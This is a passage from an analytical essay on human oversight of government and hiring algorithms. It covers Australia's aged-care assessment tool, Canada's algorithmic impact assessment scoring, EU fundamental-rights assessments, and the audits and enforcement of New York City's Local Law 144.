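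EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials in 2023, but these used earlier versions of the tool. So neither had the evidence that Green would have demanded before the tool went into use.

The department has a serious reason for standardising, because funding is limited and it wants people with similar needs to receive similar support. An assessor facing a worried family might round up every time, and somebody else would then wait longer. That is a reason to check overrides, but it doesn't justify forbidding them. The assessor has met the person, as a call screener has heard the caller, so she may well know something the form left out.

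Green's warning about blame also applies here. The department has held assessors responsible when the tool produces a wrong result, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. It can fairly hold assessors responsible for the information they enter, but hardly for a classification they have no power to change.

Politicians have moved towards an override but have not yet enacted one. *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reported that the department's rapid review of the tool, announced in June, left out human oversight. By early July the Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore the assessors' judgment, although the governing Labor party voted against it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had promised a mechanism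 of his own. In exceptional circumstances, assessors will be able to refer a decision to the department if they think it is wrong. The government expects this to start in January 2027.

The Ombudsman doubted that referral would be enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. His ten recommendations include changing the law to let assessors override the algorithm, as Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports. As of July, the bill had not passed the lower house. In November a Senate committee was still asking for the law to be changed immediately, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* and Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

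### What reviewers need

Australia's assessors lack one of these conditions, authority, which has to be usable in practice. An official who must write a page to justify disagreeing with the system, but nothing to agree with it, will mostly agree. Some agencies require a supervisor to approve overrides, which could prevent careless ones but also discourage good ones. Requiring a short reason for agreeing as well would at least make the effort more equal.

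Reviewers also need time. Someone who has to review 200 flagged cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is enough to read a score but not a case file. Reviewers also need facts that the software did not have, and the most useful source is often the person concerned. The Dutch officials who made fraud accusations did not even know why a parent's score was high.

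Green notes that asking reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can also improve the result. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that this and similar designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a deployer that chooses software by how much staff enjoy using it may end up with a less effective design.

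General warnings about automation bias do little, so training should cover the particular system's known errors. Michigan's investigators would have gained more from one worked example of a quarterly average than from a general warning to stay alert. Training also depends on having suitable staff, and the Ombudsman found that the Australian department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

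### Learning from overrides

Overrides correct individual decisions, and a log of them can also help evaluate the system. The log should contain the software's output, the reviewer's view before seeing it, the final decision, the reason for any difference and, later, what turned out to be true. If reviewers keep overturning fraud flags because "wages were averaged", someone with authority over the system can correct the method for everyone. The log can also show whether reviewers override more often in favour of one group than another. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own, and the power to override gives such biases another way to affect decisions.

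The override rate alone shows little about the quality of review. Frequent agreement could mean that the software is right or that nobody is reading the files. In the example with a 5% error rate, the reviewer overturns 58 of 1,000 outputs, which looks like active oversight, but she leaves more errors than if she had overturned none. Some official guidance nevertheless suggests that human involvement doesn't count as meaningful if people agree with an algorithm too often.

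To tell them apart, a deployer can have a second person decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. It can also mix test cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as no test result reaches a real applicant. With 100 such cases and a catch rate of 40%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether the review is worth relying on. Neither check would have exposed Michigan's averaging if the people who prepared the correct answers had used the same method, so they need to work from the law and the evidence rather than the agency's manual.

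Assessors can record their disagreement with a result even if they can't override it. Australia's health department could now ask them to note each result they consider clinically wrong, and why. Within months, it might learn whether the algorithm regularly underrates people with progressive diseases, who will need more care by the time they reach the front of the queue.

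## What must an impact assessment contain?

Green wanted agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. The usual document for this is an impact assessment, in which an organisation works out whom a system may harm, how badly, and what to do about it. In Canada, the result also determines whether a person has to make the final decision. A good assessment can stop a system before it harms anyone, but the organisation that wants the system usually writes the assessment.

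### An idea from environmental law

The model for impact assessments is the US National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on 1 January 1970. It requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement of the likely environmental effects and the alternatives before it takes a major step such as building a dam. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency can go ahead with a damaging project once it has accurately described the damage. Much of the statement's force has come from outsiders, who could comment on drafts and sue an agency that left something out.

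Privacy law and human rights practice have similar assessments, and Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* likens Canada's tool to these. But algorithmic assessments follow such models less closely than they appear to, because they often don't involve outsiders.

### The usual steps

Assessors begin an impact assessment by describing the system, its purpose and what happens as a result of each output. Suppose a government department wants a model to estimate which disability benefit claimants don't qualify. If a high score leads to a suspended payment, as it did in the Netherlands, the description has to include the suspension.

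They then identify the people affected, including the claimants and the relatives who care for them and would have to support them after a wrong refusal.

The assessors rate the likelihood and severity of each possible harm. Tests on old claims might suggest that the model would lead to wrongful refusals in 2% of cases, or 400 people a year. Severity depends on how much each person loses, how long the loss lasts and whether anyone can undo it. For example, a successful appeal restores the money but may not restore a home the claimant lost while waiting.

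The assessment must also set out the alternatives. The department could hire more officers, simplify the claim form or use the model only to approve claims. It could also decide not to use a model at all. Organisations have a reason to skip this last option, because they have often already spent money on the system by the time they write the assessment. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised this option, but the city went ahead with its system.

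The assessors then plan how to reduce the harms that remain. They might send every predicted refusal to an officer who reads the whole file, and then rate the harms again. A named official takes responsibility for the plan and for stopping the system if it fails. The department sets a date for reviewing the assessment and lists the changes that would require an earlier review. The ratings were predictions, so the review should compare them with what happened to claimants.

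### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's federal government has turned these steps into a questionnaire that departments must complete and publish. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the duty covers about 97 institutions. It applies even if an officer makes the final decision, and it covers pilots whose outputs affect real people. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt, as are systems that only automate calculations or apply a clear legal rule such as a minimum age. The exemption for calculations could be risky because a department might have described Michigan's averaging of wages as a mere calculation, although the guide does cover software that estimates the probability of fraud.

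The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in the version of May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer to a risk question adds points to a raw impact score. With invented answers, the disability model might score as follows:

| Risk area | Disability model | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 13 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
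| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 34 | 52 |
| Data | 26 | 55 |
| Total | 92 | 169 |

The model has 92 of 169 possible points, or 54%. The percentage places it in one of four levels, each with its own duties:

| Level | Share of maximum score | Peer review | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may |
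| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must |

The duties come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025. The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule on final decisions and added that people must check the system's recommendations for accuracy. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

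At 54%, the disability model is at Level III, so an officer must decide every claim. But a department can deduct 15% from its raw score if it earns at least 80% of the 77 points available from the 41 mitigation questions. If the department has 60 mitigation points (78%), its score stays at 92. If it has 62 (81%), its score falls to 78.2 (92 × 0.85), or 46% of the maximum. The model is then at Level II, and the department may let it refuse claims without an officer.

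Two points on a form can therefore allow a department to do without the officer. The deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards, but it would be better if the reward were not permission to drop another one. Many of the points also depend on whether a procedure exists rather than what it finds. In an older version of the questionnaire, departments earned two points for having a documented process for testing data for bias, whatever the tests showed.

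The rule for unknown answers is worse. The government tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it gives a department a lower risk score for not knowing. If the department didn't know the answers to risk questions worth eight of its 92 points, it would score 84, just under 50%, and reach Level II without any mitigation.

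Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into use. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### A completed questionnaire

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how a department answered the older version. Officials recalculate unemployment benefits when they receive new information about a claim, which creates about 300,000 items of work a year. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model on old claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the claims with no predicted change and send the others to officers.

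The department scored 30 points, which put the system at Level I. It answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they had lost their jobs. It rated the effect on their economic interests as "little to no impact", then explained that, at worst, the model would mark a claim as unchanged when the person was entitled to more money.

The department also reported that the model identified unchanged claims "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, or that 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged really are. On the second reading, 1,000 of every 10,000 closed claims should have led to a change, and some of those claimants would have been owed money. The questionnaire did not require the department to say which it meant.

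As safeguards, staff would check a random sample of the closed claims, and an officer would recalculate any claim if the claimant asked about it. But Level I required no notice to claimants, so an underpaid person would have had little reason to ask. The department had consulted nobody outside the federal government.

In answer to the form's question about alternatives, the department ticked that it had considered processes without automation. To explain why it preferred automation, it pasted in a paragraph about reducing the backlog. It used the same paragraph to answer five other questions, including why the effects on people's rights and on their equality and dignity would be small. Whoever read the form before publication evidently accepted these answers.

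The 2025 update to the questionnaire added more detailed questions about systems and their impacts, and more space for explanations, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The extra space will help only if someone sends back answers that don't address the question.

### Rating each right separately

The European Union will require something less mechanical. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. They have to describe:

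- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

They must then notify the authority that supervises the market. The list does not include alternatives to the system, so a bank can comply without considering whether to leave the decision to its staff. The article also sets no scoring method. The duty begins on 2 December 2027, along with the other postponed rules for these uses.

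*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a May 2026 expert note for the European Commission's research ethics team, proposes an assessment method. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, on the trade news site PPC Land, that assessors rate each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, the number of people exposed to it and the difficulty of repairing it. The method uses no numeric scores and does not average the ratings across rights.

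Some arithmetic shows why averaging is dangerous. Suppose assessors rate the disability model's effect on the right to social security as very high, its effect on data protection as medium, and its effects on four other rights as low. If low counts as 1 and very high as 4, the average is:

(4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 6 = 1.67

This falls between low and medium. A system with a medium effect on all six rights would average 2 and look worse, even though it might not leave anyone without an income. Assessors could lower the average further by adding rights that the model barely affects. The note's annex draws examples from 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and one very high rating and 34 low ones would average 1.09.

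Canada's questionnaire adds points instead of averaging them, but a total can also hide a severe effect. The 20 questions in the impact area carry at most 52 of the 169 points. A system with the worst answer to all 20 would score only 31% from that area, which is Level II. The data area, which includes questions about security classification and sources, carries slightly more points than these questions about effects on people.

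Canada's method has the advantage that the total triggers duties automatically. An official who dislikes the result has to change an answer on the published form. With separate ratings, someone has to decide what a "very high" rating requires, and a department under pressure could decide it requires very little. A government could combine the two methods by basing the level on the most severely affected right. The disability model would then be at Level IV no matter how little it affected freedom of expression.

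Mantelero's note is also for a narrower audience than the deployers who will have to comply with Article 27, because it advises researchers who apply for EU funding. Its legal notice says that it "does not constitute official EU guidance" and can't create new obligations for the Commission or its funding bodies. The note describes its method as aligned with the AI Act, but a bank that followed it would have no guarantee of satisfying a regulator. The note may matter more in practice for researchers because its checklist, Rijo reports, tells ethics reviewers to ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one.

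The note also argues that an assessment under data protection law is a poor substitute, because assessors tend to justify their conclusions in the language of data protection even though they are supposed to cover other rights too. In the disability example, they might write at length about who can see the medical records and very little about the 400 people refused.

### Colorado and California

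Colorado's AI law, as signed in May 2024, required deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment, repeat it every year and update it after a substantial change to the system. The law mainly addressed discrimination, so an error that hurt all groups equally would have received less attention. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to revise it, so the duties set out in 2024 may have changed.

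California's privacy regulator finalised rules in 2025 for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about consumers, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. Mondaq's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* explains that a business must tell people it uses the technology and, if they ask, give them meaningful information about its logic, inputs and outputs. It must also let them opt out, with several exceptions, such as when it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. As finalised, the rules gave businesses until January 2027 to comply with these duties.

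The Californian rules also require a risk assessment, in which the business weighs the risks to consumers' privacy against the benefits of the processing. The business receives many of those benefits itself. The individual rights may therefore help consumers more, since a person who opts out doesn't depend on the business to judge its own system fairly.

### The objections to self-assessment

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), law professor Andrew Selbst distinguishes two aims of an assessment. It should make a developer think about harm early, while the system is still easy to change, and it should leave records from which regulators and the public can learn. He expects companies to undermine the first aim, because they tend to turn legal duties into paperwork that protects them from liability. But he still supports assessments, partly because the records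 can be useful even if the developer considered harm only half-heartedly.

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues make a different objection in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They argue that assessors construct "impacts" as measurable stand-ins for the harm people suffer. An organisation can therefore reduce every impact defined on a form without reducing the harm. This objection would apply even if the assessor were perfectly honest. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the people affected should help decide what counts as an impact.

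Canada's process is open to both objections. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the process relies on self-assessment, as do comparable tools from Dubai and Ghana. Peer review is a partial check, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* leaves each department to select its own reviewers. If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board decides on the consequences. The directive requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision, but gives those people no way to challenge the assessment.

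Defenders of self-assessment can reply that only the department knows enough to begin. It knows what data it holds and what its officers do with a score, and it can change the design before outsiders have heard of the project. There is also a political argument. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) recommended impact statements by companies because American legislators were then reluctant to regulate AI, so the realistic alternative may have been no assessment at all. Any method that compares hundreds of systems needs some fixed categories, and a government can revise them, as Canada has.

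These are good reasons for the organisation to write the first draft, but they don't explain why it should also decide its own final score.

### Canada's visa triage

A July 2026 study lets us test the objections on a real system. Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. The model can also find some applicants eligible automatically, but it never refuses anyone. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's published assessment and its peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

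The department's assessment put the system at Level II and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department argued that officers make all refusals, and that the model only sorts applications and makes some positive findings. It also kept the model's rules and analysis hidden from officers, which should protect them from automation bias. The peer reviewers, from the National Research Council, praised the model's transparency because it is a decision tree, a series of simple questions that a person can follow. They suggested trying more complex models, but the department declined because these would be harder to explain.

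This record is more careful than the employment insurance form, and it is evidence that self-assessment is not always an empty exercise. But the reviewers mainly examined the modelling, not how officers reach decisions. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer. The department also repeatedly noted that supporting documents, such as those on bias testing, were not public, so an outsider could learn that a test existed but could not check its result.

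The applicants wrote about refusals and delays instead. One asked why officials had refused a friend a transit visa when he had 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would count against them later. Others compared waiting times, which one said had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Das and colleagues conclude that applicants can't see the criteria behind decisions and believe their nationality affects their treatment, and that the assessment neglects the burden of waiting.

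The evidence from Reddit is limited. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums, but only about 5%, or roughly 160, were in the groups of posts specifically about visitor visas. People whose applications go smoothly also have less reason to post. The study doesn't show that the model lengthened anyone's wait, and applicants could have had the same complaints about a system run entirely by officers.

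Even so, the case supports Metcalf and colleagues. The department treated a wrongful refusal as the main danger, so the impact of a model that can't refuse anyone seemed small. Yet a system that sorts applications affects who waits, and for the pregnant applicant, a visa that arrived after the birth would have been little better than a refusal. The department could have missed this even if it had answered every question honestly.

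Das and colleagues argue that the system speeds up applications that were already easy and does little for the rest. They may be right, but the system could also speed up difficult applications, since officers who no longer have to assess the eligibility of the easiest applicants have more time for the others. To find out, the department would have to compare waiting times before and after it introduced the model, for each nationality and level of complexity. It must already have the dates of application and decision, and a future version of the questionnaire could ask for this comparison.

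## What does a mandatory audit show, and what does it miss?

Canada's immigration department said it had tested its visa model for bias, but it did not publish the tests, so outsiders could not check them. An audit can provide an outside check by comparing a system with a stated standard. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission audits of some hiring software and publish the results. These audits have revealed possible disparities that would otherwise have stayed private. But they are too incomplete to show whether the software treats applicants fairly, and few employers have published one.

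### Who carries out the audit

An organisation that audits its own system has the best access. Its staff can read the code, open individual files and fix problems before the system harms anyone. But the organisation also pays for the audit and can withhold a bad result. Amsterdam's officials audited Smart Check this way by running it on old applications and, unusually, let journalists see the results.

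The organisation being audited usually pays the outside auditor and decides what the auditor sees. It may also have little information to share. Most employers that use hiring software, for example, lease it from a vendor, and Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024) that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's system or training data.

Journalists, academics and regulators can audit a system without being hired by its owner. Newsrooms, universities or taxpayers pay them, so they can publish unwelcome findings without losing a client. But unless the owner cooperates or a law requires it to, they can usually see only what a user sees, as was true of the researchers who ran simulated accounts on X.

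An auditor who can only submit inputs and observe outputs has *black-box access*. This can reveal a gap between groups but often not its cause. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) suggests that future laws could require more access. For example, a developer could let auditors run any test through a remote interface without revealing the model's confidential parameters.

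### Why an audit needs a standard

Two auditors checking the first version of Smart Check "for bias" could have reached opposite but correct conclusions if one compared false positive rates and the other compared false discovery rates. For their reports to be comparable, a standard has to specify the groups to compare, the measure to use and the data to examine. It also has to set a limit beyond which the system fails, because otherwise the auditor can report a figure but cannot say whether the system passes.

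New York's law specifies the groups and the measure. It is loose about the data and sets no limit at all.

### How Local Law 144 works

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021 and, after two postponements, began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Wright and colleagues describe it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people who apply for a job or a promotion.

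An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

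When software decides who advances, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The women's ratio is exactly at that threshold, and it would have been 0.78 if one fewer woman had advanced.

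Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio, but it doesn't require them to reach 0.8. An employer could report a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software without breaking this law. The employer might be breaking other laws against discrimination, which other bodies enforce. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

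The four-fifths rule is also crude. It ignores the number of people involved, and it can make a large disadvantage look small when most people advance. If 95 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women advance, the ratio of 0.84 is above the 0.8 threshold, even though the software rejected four times as many women as men.

Some software scores candidates and leaves the employer to choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers select half of their applicants, so this can miss disparities at the cut-offs they use. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The reported ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of these are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues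 recommend measuring disparities along the whole range of scores and disclosing the cut-offs employers use.

### What the published audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city kept no public list, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

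That percentage doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. An audit contains many ratios, some of them for small groups, so a fair tool can produce a low ratio by chance. Suppose a fair tool advances half of all applicants. In a group of 50, there is about a 6% chance that fewer than 20 advance, which would put the group's ratio below 0.8 even if the highest group's rate were only 50%. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one falls below 0.8 is 46%.

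The study by Wright and colleagues gives the opposite impression, although its figures are compatible. It covered fewer reports, and 96% of their 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues count 13 distinct reports in that study, which works out to an average of about 30 ratios per report, with slightly more than one at or below 0.8. An employer could therefore fairly describe nearly all its results as good, even though a critic could fairly say that the typical report contains a warning sign.

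The pattern of low ratios is more informative than either percentage. All of them came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the sets of results containing a low ratio, a non-White group was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of a White group. The other 59% had no clear trend, which suggests that chance explains some of them. The 41% are worth examining further, using larger samples and data on the applicants' qualifications.

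Many auditors also had trouble with the definition of the ratio. The divisor comes from the most selected group, so the ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits included a value above 1. The auditors generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If an auditor rules out the most selected group as the comparison, every other group's ratio goes up.

The law also lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a sample of 10,000 applicants, a group of 199 people could be left out. Auditors often used this exemption for Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants. The exemption prevents unreliable figures from tiny samples, but these applicants may never appear in an audit, however many years of data accumulate. An auditor could report the figure with a margin of error instead.

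The audit leaves out age and disability because the law doesn't require either. A tool that disadvantages disabled applicants could still have an impact ratio of 1 for every group in its audit.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Applicants often decline to state their sex or race, or the employer never asks. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than had supplied it. The law requires the auditor to state how many people the calculation leaves out, but not to estimate how including them might change the result.

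Gerchick and colleagues worked out the possible effect. Let *s* be the number of people in a group who advanced, *a* the number who applied and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

The lower limit assumes that none of the unknown applicants advanced, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did. If 50 people of unknown sex applied in addition to the 100 men and 100 women, and all 50 are counted as women, the women's selection rate lies between 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and 90 ÷ 150, or 60%. Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. Women could therefore have a serious disadvantage or a modest advantage, even though the published figure is 0.8.

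In the real audits, 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. That figure is close to a worst case, because it is calculated by assuming, for each group in turn, that every unknown applicant belonged to it. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed among the groups as the known ones were, the share fell to 28%. This assumption is more realistic but probably still wrong, because people who expect discrimination may be more likely to leave the question blank.

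An auditor could report how many of the unknown applicants advanced, though the law does not require it. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that this might narrow the limits, but it helps less than one might expect. Suppose 20 of the 50 advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 60 ÷ 150, or 40%, and the ratio would still be 0.8. But if the 20 who advanced were men and the 30 who didn't were women, the rates would be 70 ÷ 120 for men and 40 ÷ 130 for women, and the ratio would again be 0.53. Only better data on the applicants' sex could rule out the lower ratio.

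### Whose decisions the data describe

The law prefers *historical data*, the results of real use. An auditor may combine historical data from several employers that use the same tool. This gives larger samples, which small employers need, but it can hide one employer's problem behind another's good record. In an invented example, two employers use the same tool with different cut-offs:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio for women |
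|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Combined | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

Employer B could post the combined figure of 0.94 and comply with the law. In theory, it could post an audit that contains none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit included. They also found identical results in reports posted by different employers. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue probably drew on the same analyses.

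If too little historical data exists, the auditor may use *test data*, which the law defines only as data that isn't historical. About 16% of the reports used it. Some test data consisted of randomly generated scores. Such a score is as likely to exceed the median for a woman as for a man, so with enough invented applicants the ratio will be close to 1 whatever the real software does. It would be more honest to report that there isn't yet enough evidence to audit the tool.

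Audits are also difficult to compare from one year to the next. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year that the employer uses the tool. Some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones. Employers and auditors often posted the new report at the same web address, which erased the old one. Since the audits rarely identified the version of the tool, a reader who found both reports couldn't tell whether a better ratio meant the software had improved.

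### Employers that published nothing

The audits come from a small and probably unrepresentative group of employers. Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues, who searched for much longer, found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

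The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, software is covered only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore lease the same tool and have different duties. Each employer judges for itself how much weight it gives the score, and doesn't have to publish that judgment. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, considers itself exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*.

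Some employers may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. The city could fine them at most $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered employers protection from such claims in return for publishing. Employers with good results have less reason to hide them, so the published ratios are probably better than those of hiring software in general.

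The notices to candidates do little to correct this. The theory behind the law is that informed job seekers will avoid employers whose software treats them badly, and so push employers towards fairer tools. But few people looking for work are in a position to skip an application because of an impact ratio. Employers also don't have to offer an assessment by a person unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

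### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances.

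Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how companies had posted the results. DCI Consulting, which published the article on its website, is one of the busiest auditors under the law and has an interest in persuading employers that enforcement will become stricter. The law firm DLA Piper gives the same figures.

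Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations, so the city's count may be more accurate than it looks. But the city found the 32 companies through publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. It therefore checked employers that had made some effort to comply and left out those that had published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The state's auditors found one likely reason: 75% of their test calls to the city's information line never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

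Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more without complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. But the department needed no special powers to read 32 published audits carefully. It had a formal workbook for these reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office, though it could have.

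The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review audits more thoroughly, check that employers renew them each year and ask for demonstrations of the software. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to examine why it received so few complaints, look for violations nobody had complained about, or investigate all 17 potential violations. These refusals matter more than the promises because a department that waits for complaints will rarely hear from applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

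The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The department also issued a policy statement warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms, and in October it proposed a rule to stop firms from escaping liability under consumer law by blaming their technology. The new division could easily recalculate the ratios in a published audit, and it could do far more with the raw data if the department demands them.

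### Who may call themselves an auditor

Under Local Law 144, an auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, as Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* explains. The employer can choose and pay its auditor, then hire a different one the following year.

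An auditor who wants repeat business can lawfully please a client through the choice of period, the employers whose data to combine and the comparison group. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or model with the most flattering result. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is 0.75, but sampling error raises the measured ratio to at least 0.8 in 30% of samples. An auditor who tries five separate samples and reports the best one has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of reporting a ratio of at least 0.8, and every number in the report would still be accurate. Requiring the auditor to register the choice of data before seeing any results would help prevent this.

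California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state AI law. Newsom later ordered officials to complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

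The law, as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from evaluating their own work or having an interest that could reasonably impair their objectivity, though reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such an interest. People who had a material role in the subject of the audit as employees of the organisation can't audit it for the next 12 months, and auditors can't negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped them from accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards. The legislature dropped that rule, so auditors can still hope for a job with the client while they do the audit, and apply for one as soon as it ends.

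The new law requires auditors to be independent and to have the necessary expertise, but it exempts licensed accountants from both rules if they comply with their own profession's standards. The exemption is reasonable for conflicts of interest, which accountants have long had to manage, but that experience doesn't make them good at testing a hiring model.

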